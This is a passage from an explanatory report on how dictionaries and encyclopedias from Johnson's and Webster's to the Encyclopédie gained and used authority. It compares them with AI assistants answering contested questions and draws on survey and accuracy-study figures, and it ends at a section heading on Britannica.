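# What the history of encyclopedias and dictionaries suggests about AI assistants as judges of contested questions

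## What gives a reference work authority, and why the question now reaches AI assistants

Reference works are books and websites that people consult for answers rather than read from start to finish. People have long used the best-known kinds, dictionaries and encyclopedias, to settle arguments about the meaning of a word or the date of a battle. People now take many such arguments to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. These chat products are built on large language models, which are systems trained to predict and produce text.

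A generation ago, someone arguing about whether a leader was a dictator might have looked the word up in a dictionary and read out the definition. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC asked four AI assistants, "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Orbán was prime minister of Hungary at the time. They chose the question from those their audiences had asked, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

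A dictionary defines "dictator" and leaves the reader to decide whether the word fits Orbán. An assistant that directly answers the question "Is Orbán a dictator?" has to define the word, pick the relevant facts about Hungary and apply the definition to them, all in a few sentences.

### Where authority comes from

A work has reference authority when people accept its entries as settling a question without checking further. A Scrabble player who takes back tiles because the word isn't in the agreed dictionary is treating that dictionary as an authority, while a reader who looks up a word and then compares three other dictionaries is treating the first one as evidence.

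A reference work can get its authority from expertise, procedure, official backing, or habit and market position, and most successful works have had more than one of these. Expertise is the one publishers like to advertise. The Henry Ford's *Information at Your Fingertips* (2021), a short history from an American museum, says that subject experts write encyclopedias and editors vet them, and gives the example of Denis Diderot, who recruited Voltaire, Rousseau and Montesquieu for his *Encyclopédie* in eighteenth-century France. Procedure means the rules for gathering evidence, writing entries and correcting mistakes. Readers who don't know who wrote a Wikipedia article may still rely on it because Wikipedia's rules call for sources that anyone can look up.

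A reference work has official backing when a government, court, church or school requires it or defers to it. Habit and market position can give a work authority without such backing. Sears Roebuck, the American retailer, took over the *Encyclopædia Britannica* in the 1920s and sold sets through its mail-order catalogs. Families could buy encyclopedias in installments, and many kept them on shelves where guests would see them, as The Henry Ford notes. A child in such a house used the set because it was the only one there, not because of its contributors' credentials.

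Readers may trust a reference work because of its expertise and sound procedure, which give them some reason to think an entry is correct. Official backing and habit can also give a work authority, whether or not it is correct.

### Facts, words and values

Authority also varies by subject. People readily accept an encyclopedia's authority on facts, such as how many elections Orbán won, and a dictionary's authority on the meanings of words, such as "dictator". Few would say they rely on either for judgments of value, such as whether his way of governing deserved condemnation. But "dictator" expresses blame, so anyone who decides what it means also partly decides who deserves blame.

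The people who write dictionaries disagree about what kind of authority they should claim over words. A descriptive dictionary records how people use words, while a prescriptive one sets out how they should use them. Suppose many writers apply "dictator" to elected leaders who have brought the courts and the press under their control. A descriptive editor who finds enough examples will add that sense, but a prescriptive editor may call the same examples mistakes.

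The difference between describing usage and prescribing it is clear to editors but tends to disappear when readers argue about a word. Someone who quotes a dictionary in an argument is nearly always using it prescriptively, as proof that the other person has the word wrong, even if its editors meant only to report how people use it. Editors can therefore acquire an authority over correct usage that they never claimed and may sincerely reject.

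### Definitions that stay in dispute

No amount of evidence about usage would settle disputes over some words. The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the standard account of such words in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956). He held that people will always dispute the proper use of certain concepts, with respectable arguments on each side but none that can persuade everyone. Democracy was one of his main examples.

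Gallie set out several conditions. The concept must be appraisive, meaning that applying it credits something with a valued achievement. Calling a country a democracy, for example, is normally praise. The achievement must also be complex. For democracy, Gallie listed the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, the equal right of all citizens to reach political office, and citizens' continuing participation in political life. People can rank these parts differently, so one person sees a democracy where another sees a country that merely holds elections. The concept must be open, because circumstances change what counts as the achievement in ways that nobody can predict. Many early champions of popular government never considered votes for women. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the word, and must use the word partly to defend its own ranking against theirs.

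These conditions fit the argument over Orbán fairly well, though the contested concept is democracy more than dictatorship. People on both sides may have every fact right and still disagree. Those who put majority choice first will point out that he won four elections in a row, while those who care more about fair access to office will cite his critics' complaints that he tilted the courts, the election rules and the press toward his own party.

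One could object that these two people mean different things by "democracy" and so don't really disagree. Gallie saw this problem and added the condition that all sides must trace their use of the word back to an original exemplar whose authority they share. For democracy, he could offer only a long tradition of demands, revolts and reforms directed against inequality. This is probably the weakest part of his account, because almost anyone can claim a tradition that vague and broad.

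David Plunkett and Tim Sundell offered a different solution in "Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms" (2013). They argued that two people can really disagree even if they mean different things by a word. In one of their examples, one speaker insists that the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete and another insists that he was not. They agree about how fast the horse ran and what he won. The first uses "athlete" in a way that covers animals and the second in a way that covers only people, so each sentence is true as its speaker means it. They still disagree about which way of using "athlete" is better for the purpose at hand, such as drawing up a list of the greatest athletes of the century. Although the exchange sounds like an argument about the horse, each speaker is arguing for a use of the word by using it that way. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic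 negotiation.

A rough test for such a dispute is to imagine that two people agree on everything that happened in Hungary and on how most English speakers use "dictator". If they still disagree about whether Orbán was one, they are disagreeing about how people ought to use the word, and behind that, about how other governments and voters ought to treat a leader like him. Many speakers would object that they are talking about Orbán, not vocabulary. The objection has some force, but people don't always recognize what they are really disagreeing about, and the account doesn't depend on their recognizing it.

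If Plunkett and Sundell are right, a descriptive dictionary has little to offer these two people, because they already know how others use the word. If the entry ends the argument anyway, it does so only through the dictionary's authority, and the editors have in effect decided a question that their evidence did not cover. An assistant that replies "yes" or "no" also decides that question, but more openly.

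### How many people ask assistants

The use of generative AI to get information has grown quickly. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% of people surveyed had used it this way in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. About 18% had used it to answer factual questions, compared with 11% in 2025 and 6% in 2024 in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). The 2026 figures come from a poll of about 2,000 people in each of nine countries, which Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher ran from August to September 2026 and describe in *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). The comparisons over time use only the six countries included in all three years.

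The results for Americans are similar. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so many people who never open a chatbot still get AI answers.

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and outside work they use it mostly for "asking", according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). An earlier study by OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming, which the company summarized in *How people are using ChatGPT*, drew on 1.5 million conversations. Information-seeking made up 24% of use, up from 14% a year before, and users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reported. Together those figures imply roughly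 600 million requests for information a day to ChatGPT alone by mid-2025. Most of them surely had nothing to do with contested questions, but even a small fraction would be more than any dictionary's editors ever dealt with.

It is harder to say whether assistants have reference authority, in the sense that people stop searching once they have an answer. Of the people who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% told Simon and his coauthors that they trusted the answers. But 64% said they used it because it was fast and easy, and only 21% because it gave them more reliable information than other sources. That looks like the authority of a household encyclopedia, which rested on being close at hand. *Where to for Encyclopaedias in the Age of Artificial Intelligence?* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a conference talk in which the media scholar Giota Alevizou offered another explanation. She described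 an era in which authority derives from plausibility, so that people believe an answer because it sounds right. The surveys do not test her idea directly, but the two explanations are compatible, since people may start using assistants for convenience and continue because the answers read well.

News is a partial exception, since people are warier of chatbots there. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people worldwide used chatbots for news each week, and 1% called AI their main source. Only 20% of the public trusted news from chatbots, though 44% of chatbot users did. A third of those who used chatbots for news had asked one how reliable a news source was, which makes the assistant a judge of other authorities. In the 27 countries where the researchers asked about checking, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% of people said they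 always or often clicked through to the original source, so more than half of these users did not report doing so often.

### How good the answers are

The EBU and BBC ran one of the largest tests of the answers such people get. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorializing (adding a slant the source lacked) and context.

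They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini did far worse than the others:

| Assistant | Answers with a significant problem of any kind | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
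| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The headline figure overstates how often the assistants made factual errors, because much of it reflects bad or missing citations, many of them from Gemini. The graders also worked for broadcasters that were campaigning for more control over how AI companies use their journalism. The 20% figure for accuracy problems is the better guide to factual error, and it is still high for something people use as a reference work.

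Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 40% of the answers about Orbán, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU attributed the problems with Orbán to the need to separate fact from opinion and say who holds which view. The assistants also had trouble with a plain fact that changed from day to day, the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, where 47% of answers had problems. Of 3,113 questions, including local ones, the assistants refused only 17.

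The models tested were those of mid-2025, and they were already improving. The share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in a test the BBC published in February 2025 to 37% in the BBC's portion of the later study. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that the broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the study on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have followed. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results.

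Newer tests by other groups had more favorable results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how chatbots, search engines and the AI summaries above search results handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries did worse. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and on the sensitive civic questions no chatbot repeated the central falsehood. But some gave outdated rules as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and a few chatbots changed their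 answers from one day to the next.

That last fault has no real counterpart in print. Everyone who owns the same edition of a dictionary has the same entry, so a critic can quote it, gather support and press the editors to change it. Two neighbors who ask an assistant about Orbán may get different answers, and neither will see the other's. This difference affects how far the history of reference works can guide thinking about assistants. This report covers that history from Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 to Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025. It examines how each work gained its authority, how its makers used that authority, who could challenge them, and how several of them lost it.

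## English dictionaries from Johnson to Webster's Third

In 1746 a group of London booksellers hired Samuel Johnson, a struggling writer who had left Oxford without a degree, to compile an English dictionary. Italy and France had academies whose members worked on dictionaries for decades. Johnson had a handful of copyists and no official position, so he had to give readers some other reason to accept his rulings.

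In his *Plan* of 1747, an open letter to the Earl of Chesterfield, Johnson relied on the authority of more famous men. Chesterfield was a secretary of state and a respected judge of good English, and Johnson wanted him as a patron. Johnson wrote that he had once wondered whether to decide disputes over correct usage or merely to set out each question and show the votes on both sides. Chesterfield had persuaded him to give his own judgment, and he hoped readers would accept it as "a kind of vicarious jurisdiction" that he exercised for the earl. He also raised the objection "who shall judge the judges?" and answered that Alexander Pope, the leading poet of the previous generation, had chosen many of the writers he would quote. But the same objection applies to Pope, since nobody had appointed him either.

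One of Johnson's main aims in the *Plan* was "to fix the English language", meaning to stop it from changing. He intended to settle the pronunciation of words and to put a mark of disgrace on barbarous ones. He had doubts even then, and warned that skill might prolong the life of words but would rarely make them permanent.

By 1755, after eight years of work, Johnson's doubts had become a conviction that no dictionary could stop English from changing. In the *Preface to the Dictionary*, he admitted that he had "flattered" himself for a while that his could, as his admirers still expected. He compared a lexicographer who hopes to "embalm his language" to someone selling an elixir that prolongs life to a thousand years. Trade, science, fashion and translation, he wrote, would keep changing English whatever he printed. He had also stopped relying on Chesterfield, who had done little for him,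 and told readers that he had written the book "without any patronage of the great".

Johnson remained partly prescriptive, though. In the Preface he says that he registers the language rather than forming it, but also that every language has its absurdities, "which it is the duty of the lexicographer to correct or proscribe". He tried to reconcile these positions by recording old irregularities, such as "length" from "long", and opposing mistakes that careless writers had introduced more recently. He had once hoped to stop the language from changing, but now he aimed only to slow the change.

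### Quotations as evidence

Johnson's most important innovation in English lexicography was the scale on which he printed his evidence. He read English writers, collected passages that showed words in use, and arranged them by date under the senses they illustrated. The dictionary had about 42,000 entries and more than 110,000 quotations. Some quotations only proved that a word existed, while others showed how a sense had developed or which constructions good writers preferred. He kept each author's spelling where it differed from his own, so that the reader could "balance suffrages, and judge between us". Readers who disagreed with Johnson could therefore find some of the evidence against him on the same page.

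However, Johnson had chosen that material himself. He took most of his quotations from writers before the Restoration of 1660, because he thought English had since drifted toward French, and he rarely went back further than Sir Philip Sidney, who died in 1586. He meant to exclude living authors but made a few exceptions, some of them for friends. He included some words on his own authority, without a quotation. He also shortened many passages, and admitted that his cuts could make a clergyman seem to abandon his own doctrine. Readers who checked his definitions against the quotations couldn't see what he had left out.

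Johnson's opinions are easier to see. He defined "excise" as "a hateful tax levied upon commodities" and called the officials who assessed it "wretches". He defined oats as a grain that the English generally gave to horses, but that "in Scotland appears to support the people". He defined a pension as an allowance given without anything in return, and added that in England people generally understood it to mean "pay given to a state hireling for treason to his country". The pamphlet *The Meaning of "Pension"* points out that Johnson accepted a pension from George III in 1762 and still kept that definition in all four editions published in his lifetime.

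Johnson's friend James Boswell, in *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D.* (1791), conceded that such entries "cannot be fully defended". He also recorded one that the printer struck out before publication. Under "renegado", meaning a deserter to the enemy, Johnson had added that "sometimes we say a Gower", after a lord who had abandoned the Jacobite cause.

These jokes probably did the dictionary little harm, because there were few of them among tens of thousands of serious entries and readers already knew what oats were. Johnson's preference for older, literary English mattered more, because a reader could not spot it in any single entry. The dictionary became a standard work without legal backing and remained one well into the nineteenth century. The actor David Garrick, Johnson's former pupil, wrote a poem celebrating that one Englishman had beaten "forty French".

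### The French alternative

The forty were the members of the Académie française, which Louis XIII formally established in 1635 under the protection of his chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu. Its statutes made it responsible for giving French "règles certaines" (definite rules) and for making the language pure and eloquent, according to the Académie's history of the dictionary. Since 1672 its protector has been the king or head of state, according to the Académie's chronology (2025).

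The crown also protected the Académie's dictionary from competition. In 1674 Louis XIV granted the Académie a *Privilège pour l'impression du dictionnaire de l'académie françoise*, which barred printers in his territories from producing any other new French dictionary until the Académie's had appeared and for twenty years afterward. Offenders faced a fine of 15,000 livres and the loss of their stock. The stated reasons were partly commercial, since printing would be expensive and copyists might have leaked the members' methods. Another stated reason was that counterfeit dictionaries could not have the authority of a work by a company the late king had chosen.

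The ban did not work very well. Pierre Richelet had his dictionary printed in Geneva in 1680. Antoine Furetière, a member of the Académie, prepared another. His colleagues expelled him for it in 1685, and a printer in Amsterdam published it in 1690. The Académie's own first edition followed in 1694, nearly sixty years after the work began. It defined about 18,000 words and quoted no authors. Johnson had to show readers why they should believe him, whereas the academicians offered themselves as the model of good usage and printed their rulings without evidence.

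Johnson thought the example of the language academies proved his point about change, since French had visibly changed under their supervision. He hoped that "the spirit of English liberty" would prevent or destroy any English academy.

State backing has kept the Académie française going through delays that would probably have put a commercial publisher out of business. Work on the ninth edition of its dictionary began in 1986, and the members presented the complete text to President Emmanuel Macron in November 2024. The BBC's *France's new dictionary struggles to keep up with the times* (2024) reported that a group of linguists called the effort "so excessively tardy that it is perfectly useless". The new edition had no entry for "smartphone", and its definition of marriage, from a volume finished years earlier, no longer matched French law. The Académie has since started a tenth edition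 and put the first 633 words online in June 2026. It has described itself as the judge of the language "par essence et en droit" (by its nature and in law). It keeps that official role but has lost much of its authority as a reference, because a French reader who wants to know what an ordinary new word means still has to look in a commercial dictionary.

### Webster, Worcester and the American standard

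Noah Webster, a Connecticut schoolteacher and lawyer, thought that an independent United States needed its own dictionary. His 1783 spelling book sold tens of millions of copies over the following century. In the preface to his *American Dictionary of the English Language* (1828), quoted in Merriam-Webster's *Happy Birthday, Webster's 1828!*, he argued that Americans and the English should keep as much of a common language as they could. But words express ideas, he reasoned, and two countries with different institutions would not have all the same ideas, so a word such as "congress" needed a definition that fitted the American government.

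Webster's project was religious too. He had become a devout evangelical, filled the dictionary with quotations from the Bible, and based many of his etymologies on the assumption that all languages descended from one spoken before the Tower of Babel. He avoided Johnson's kind of sarcasm. In the entry reproduced by Webster's Dictionary 1828, he defined "excise" as "an inland duty or impost" and gave coffee, soap and candles as examples. But under "education" he told parents that a religious education was "indispensable" for their children. Because he was serious, this opinion is harder to discount than Johnson's joke about oats.

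On the title page of *An American Dictionary of the English Language*, Webster promised spellings "according to general usage, or to just principles of analogy". Analogy meant spelling related words on the same pattern, so that "defense" would match "defensive". The "or" gave him a good deal of freedom, because he could appeal to analogy wherever general usage didn't suit him.

Americans accepted some of Webster's preferred spellings, including "color", "center", "defense" and "traveler", but rejected others he tried, such as "tung" for "tongue" and "wimmen" for "women". Most of the successful spellings changed a letter or two, and several were already in use in Britain or America. "Tung" would have been easy to learn, but anyone who used it would have looked unable to spell, and schools and printers had little reason to adopt it first.

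Webster's dictionary cost $20 and sold only about 2,500 copies in its first edition. Joseph Worcester, a Massachusetts scholar who had helped to abridge it, published a capable competitor in 1830, with spellings closer to British practice. Webster accused him of plagiarism in 1834, and Worcester denied it. The quarrel continued after Webster died in 1843. The brothers George and Charles Merriam, printers in Springfield, Massachusetts, bought the unsold sheets of Webster's last edition and the right to revise it. In 1847 they issued a one-volume version for $6.

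Both publishers then collected endorsements from professors and politicians and lobbied school authorities. Many literary people in Boston preferred Worcester, and Oliver Wendell Holmes joked that they swore their oaths on Worcester's dictionary instead of the Bible. But the Merriams sold Webster's to schools in large numbers, the Government Printing Office adopted it as its guide, and by the 1870s Worcester had lost. Printers need one spelling for each word and teachers need one correct answer, so each large customer that chose Webster's gave others a reason to choose it too.

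By then, much less of the winning dictionary was Webster's own work. His son-in-law Chauncey Goodrich had removed many of the odder spellings, and the German scholar C. A. F. Mahn had replaced the etymologies for the 1864 edition. Many critics had thought Worcester the more careful lexicographer, so price and salesmanship mattered at least as much as scholarship in the outcome. The Merriam company nevertheless advertised its dictionaries as the "supreme authority", as David Skinner describes in his history *The Story of Ain't* (2012). The claim rested on the habit schools and printers had of using the book, and readers who had grown up with it had little reason to question the claim.

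### What Philip Gove changed

*Webster's New International Dictionary, Second Edition* (1934) had 600,000 entries, including Bible names, historical events and the rules of bridge. Its editors also passed judgment freely. They called the Apache people warlike nomads "of relatively low culture", for example, and the Aleuts "semi-civilized". They modeled its pronunciations on formal public lectures. Skinner repeats a joke from the period that when Webster's gave two pronunciations, the first was Boston and the second was New England.

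Philip Gove, a former naval officer who had published research on Johnson's dictionary, took charge of the third edition in the early 1950s. Humanities' *Ain't That the Truth* (2009), drawing on Herbert Morton's history of the project, reports that Gove first had to fit more than 100,000 new words into a single volume. To make room, he removed 250,000 old entries, including words that nobody had used since 1755. He cut most proper names and encyclopedic material, including the entry for Charles Dickens, but the dictionary did include "dickensian", with a lowercase "d".

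He then required editors to write each definition as a single phrase, with commas only between items in a series. The rule made some definitions clearer but made others absurd, such as the entry for "door", which listed swinging, sliding, rolling, revolving and folding doors before giving a door's purpose.

Gove's editors drew on a file of about ten million citations and quoted a much wider range of sources than their predecessors. Shakespeare and the Bible still supplied the most quotations, but the editors also quoted the television host Art Linkletter and Polly Adler, a brothel keeper and best-selling author.

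The change to usage labels caused the most trouble. Webster's Second had used many, including "incorrect", "improper", "erroneous" and "ludicrous". Gove kept five: slang, nonstandard, substandard, obsolete and archaic. He dropped "colloquial", which editors used for conversational language but many readers took to mean regional or wrong. He expected the quotations to show where a word was suitable, but did not explain this in the introduction, so readers who looked for the old labels had no way to know that the quotations were meant to replace them.

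The differences were often smaller than the later argument suggested. Humanities gives these examples:

| Word | Second edition (1934) | Third edition (1961) |
|---|---|---|
| chaise longue | One pronunciation | Several, with the form "lounge" marked as a folk etymology |
| enthuse | Colloquial | No such label |
| irregardless | Erroneous and humorous | Nonstandard |

### "Ain't" and the attack

Gove wrote the entry for "ain't" himself. When the word meant "am not", "is not" or "are not", he noted that many people disapproved of it and that less educated speakers used it more, but that it was "used orally in most parts of the U.S. by many cultivated speakers", especially in "ain't I". He labeled it substandard when it meant "has not" or "have not".

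In September 1961 Merriam's public relations firm sent out a release about Webster's Third. It featured the part of the "ain't" entry that said cultivated speakers used the word, but left out the entry's mention of disapproval. The firm also boasted that the editors had quoted the actress Betty Grable and the crime novelist Mickey Spillane. Newspapers ran headlines announcing that "ain't" was now acceptable, and Merriam's later correction made little difference. Much of the public formed its view of a 2,700-page book from the publisher's misleading account of one entry.

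The criticism soon went beyond "ain't". An editor at the New York Times complained that the company had removed "all guideposts to usage". *Life* magazine said it would keep using Webster's Second for questions of style. In the *Atlantic*, the usage writer Wilson Follett called the editors saboteurs, though many of his examples were as minor as "center around" and "due to".

Dwight Macdonald made the most serious case against Webster's Third in the *New Yorker* in 1962. He objected that Gove's editors had no clear test for slang and had withheld information people needed by dropping the label "colloquial". He also rejected the idea that usage alone makes a word correct. If nine-tenths of Americans wrote "inviduous", he argued, the tenth who kept to "invidious" would still be right. He accepted that language changes but thought dictionaries could and should slow the change, a view very close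 to the one Johnson had reached by 1755.

The linguist James Sledd led the reply and called Macdonald the "most eloquently mistaken" of the critics. He and other defenders showed that many reviewers had not read the entries they attacked. *Life* condemned "finalize" and "concretize", though both had appeared in Webster's Second without a warning label. Macdonald attributed five principles to Gove, including "Correctness rests upon usage", but Gove had quoted them from a list endorsed by the National Council of Teachers of English. Macdonald took the list as proof that modern linguistics had shaped the whole dictionary, whereas Gove had written that linguistics had so far influenced lexicography mainly in pronunciation.

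The defenders were mostly right about the details. But Macdonald was roughly right about Gove's sympathies, since Gove had quoted the principles with approval, and the defenders' corrections did not address the argument about "invidious". Linguists could show that nearly every word now thought correct had once been a mistake or a novelty, but Macdonald could accept that and still want editors to resist new ones. The two sides disagreed about what a dictionary is for, and they could not settle that with a citation file.

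### A rival with a panel of judges

James Parton, president of the American Heritage Publishing Company, was so unhappy with the Third that he tried to buy Merriam in 1962. He said he would take the book out of print, go back to the Second and quickly publish a fourth edition. The attempt failed, and Merriam's owners sold the company to Encyclopædia Britannica in 1964.

Parton's company then produced a competitor, *The American Heritage Dictionary* (1969), with a usage panel of about a hundred writers, editors and scholars, Macdonald among them. The editors polled the panel on disputed usages and printed the percentage who accepted each one. The book became a best seller. It was less conservative than the Third in at least one respect, since it printed the common four-letter word for sex that Gove's team had left out.

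The panel was a reasonable attempt at the problem Johnson had raised in his *Plan*. The editors named the judges, and readers could see whether nearly all of them objected to a usage or only half. But the publisher had chosen the panelists, mostly from established literary circles, so a vote measured the opinion of that group rather than that of educated speakers in general. The editors' views also shifted, and by the fourth edition they noted that even educated speakers used "ain't" in expressions such as "say it ain't so", which broadly supported Gove. The publisher disbanded the panel in 2018.

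### Whether the record was neutral, and whether readers wanted it

Gove held that the basic job of a dictionary was to record language, "not set its style". The linguist Geoff Nunberg doubted that this distinguished Gove from his opponents. He argued in NHPR's *When Words Were Worth Fighting Over* that all dictionaries describe the language, and that what changes is the editors' idea of what the language is. Macdonald saw English as essentially a literary tradition with slang at its edges. An editor with that idea and one with Gove's could both report usage honestly and still produce different dictionaries, because they would collect their evidence from different people.

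Some of Gove's entries also show that leaving out a judgment can make a description less accurate. The Third defined one sense of the noun "jew" as a person who drives a hard bargain and gave it no label, although it noted that the corresponding verb was usually taken to be offensive. People's offense at the noun was part of how the word was used, so the entry was incomplete without it. Macdonald's complaint about "colloquial" has some force for the same reason. Gove was right that readers misunderstood the label, but he could have replaced it with a clearer one.

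The evidence for a descriptive claim can also be weak. When critics pressed Gove for proof that many cultivated speakers said "ain't", he answered, "There is no large file of evidence being withheld." He was probably right about the speakers, but he had relied on his own judgment where readers most needed citations. Recording usage is still more neutral than ruling on it in one important way, because a critic with better evidence can show that an entry is wrong.

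The claim that readers wanted a record is weaker. Johnson noticed in 1747 that people expected a dictionary to solve "almost every difficulty", and his supporters then demanded that he fix the language. *Life* wanted a guide to good English, the American Heritage company found a large market for one, and some judges later refused to rely on the Third. Nunberg observed in 2012 that people still treated an entry as official recognition of a word, even though dictionaries by then added new words very readily. Most of the surviving complaints are poor evidence about ordinary users, because they come from professional writers, who had their own standing to protect. But Merriam had spent a century selling its books as the supreme authority, so it could hardly expect customers to notice that the editor had stopped claiming that role.

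The dispute ended Merriam's position as the unquestioned American authority, but the company kept the Third in print and went on selling smaller dictionaries based on it. Readers who disliked the Third's approach now had a respectable alternative.

### Who paid for the standard

A common standard has large benefits. It lets strangers read each other's letters and contracts, and Johnson hoped it would let foreigners and later generations read English authors. But it mainly burdened the people whose speech was furthest from it, who saw many of their words left out and had to relearn how to speak. Johnson did not visit mines, ships or workshops to collect the words their workers used. He thought much of the vocabulary of laborers and traders too short-lived to record, and was content to let it "perish with other things unworthy of preservation". Webster, in the *Preface to An American Dictionary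 of the English Language*, recalled that he had written his spelling book partly to correct a "vicious pronunciation" among "the common people".

In 1977 the families of a group of Black pupils at Martin Luther King Junior Elementary School sued the school district in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The children spoke African American English, which has its own consistent grammar. For instance, "He be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working at the moment. The families' lawyers argued that teachers heard such sentences as signs of low ability and that the school had failed to teach the children to read. In 1979 Judge Charles Joiner ruled that the teachers had created a barrier to learning by failing to take account of the children's home language.

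The teachers, not any dictionary entry, caused that harm by treating a difference from standard English as a defect in the child, an attitude that Webster had helped build into American schooling. Joiner accepted that the children needed to learn standard English. He ordered the district to help their teachers recognize the language the children already spoke and use that knowledge to teach them to read.

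## The Encyclopédie and the Encyclopædia Britannica

Johnson and Webster put their opinions into a few of their definitions. Denis Diderot, who edited the French *Encyclopédie* with the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert, wanted the whole work to change how its readers thought. In his article "Encyclopédie", published in the fifth volume in November 1755, he wrote that a good dictionary should "change the common way of thinking" (in the translation used by Université Paris Nanterre). He also called for intellectual courage and wrote that "all things must be examined", a passage quoted in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2018).

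The project had begun more modestly in the 1740s, as a translation of Ephraim Chambers's English *Cyclopaedia* of 1728. The Paris printer André-François Le Breton, who also produced the court's official almanac, did not intend to publish anything provocative, according to Andrew Curran in *How Diderot’s Encyclopedia Challenged the King* (2019). Diderot and d'Alembert recruited more than 150 contributors, including the keeper of the king's natural history collection and a tutor to the king's children. By 1772 subscribers had 17 volumes of text and 11 of engravings.

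The contributors disagreed about religion. The abbé Mallet was a Catholic theologian, Voltaire believed in a God who had revealed no scripture, and the baron d'Holbach was an atheist. In a notice to readers, the *Encyclopédie* explained that each author answered for his own articles, and that its editors would be tyrants if they forced colleagues to share their views. Many entries were therefore quite orthodox. The editors had more freedom in arranging the entries.

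### Arrangement as argument

The first volume included a large foldout chart of human knowledge, which divided all subjects among three faculties of the mind. History came under memory, poetry under imagination and philosophy under reason. Diderot took the scheme from the English philosopher Francis Bacon, but he placed religion under reason, whereas Bacon had kept revealed theology apart from the three faculties. As Curran points out, this change implied that readers could judge religious claims as they would judge any others. On the same branch, Diderot listed superstition as an abuse of religion and put black magic close by.

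Curran also sees an argument in the alphabetical order, which could put a sacred subject next to an account of how to make brass. The order is harder to accept as a deliberate challenge, because Chambers and most French dictionary makers had used it too. In practice, it scattered related subjects across many volumes, so readers depended on the editors' cross-references to find them.

The Encyclopédie had almost 62,000 cross-references, spread over about 23,000 of its 74,000 articles. Most simply sent readers to related subjects, but Diderot gave some another purpose in his article "Encyclopédie". Where an article dealt with a national prejudice, its author should present the prejudice respectfully, with everything that made it plausible, and then refer readers to other articles whose principles undermined it. In the same passage, he said that skillful cross-references would give the work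 the power to change the common way of thinking.

Diderot gave an example of a related trick, a cross-reference used as satire. The article "Cordelier" praises the Franciscan friars at some length, then adds "see Hood". "Hood" explains that the Franciscans once split into two parties over whether their hoods should be narrow or wide. The quarrel lasted more than a century, and four popes issued decrees before it ended. Diderot observed that the reference might make a reader suspect the praise was ironic. A censor who read the two articles separately would have found nothing to cut, since one compliments the friars and the other recounts church history.

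Diderot described the method in the Encyclopédie itself, where the censors could also read it, so it was less secret than it sounds. Nobody knows how many readers followed the cross-references, or how many of those changed their minds. But an editor could clearly influence readers this way without printing a false or even a disputed statement.

### Two bans and a secret censor

In late 1751 the abbé de Prades, a contributor to the *Encyclopédie*, defended a thesis at the Sorbonne that its theologians first approved and then condemned as heretical, which gave the work's enemies an opportunity to attack it. In February 1752 the king's council banned the first two volumes for "destroying royal authority" and encouraging a spirit of revolt, as quoted in Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025). The ban did not last. Malesherbes, the official in charge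 of the book trade, sympathized with the editors, and the third volume came out in 1753. In its preface, *Avertissement des Editeurs*, d'Alembert wrote that the government had seemed to want the work to continue. By 1757 the number of subscribers had doubled to 4,000, according to the New World Encyclopedia.

The second suppression was more serious. After a man stabbed Louis XV in 1757, officials became much less tolerant of irreligious books. In early 1759 the Parlement of Paris, a law court, stopped sales of the *Encyclopédie*, the royal council revoked its license, and Pope Clement XIII condemned it. The council also ordered the publishers to refund 72 livres to each subscriber, but hardly any seem to have asked for it. D'Alembert had already left the project, but Diderot finished the text in Paris with the chevalier de Jaucourt, who wrote about 17,000 articles, while officials deliberately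 ignored their work. The last ten volumes of text appeared together around the end of 1765, with a title page that falsely gave Neuchâtel, in Switzerland, as the place of publication.

In 1764 Diderot looked up one of his articles in the printed sheets and found passages missing. The printer, Le Breton, afraid of prosecution, had been cutting risky material after Diderot approved the final proofs, and had burned the manuscripts. Diderot was furious, but he finished the work and did not tell the subscribers. In 1947 Douglas Gordon and Norman Torrey published many of the lost passages from a surviving set of proofs.

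The bans did not reduce the *Encyclopédie*'s authority with its readers, and may have increased it by suggesting that the editors had something to say. Readers knew that French books had to pass the official censors and could allow for that, but they could not allow for Le Breton's secret cuts. They trusted the articles partly because named experts had written them, but in the later volumes some of those experts had not approved what appeared under their names.

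### How Britannica built its name

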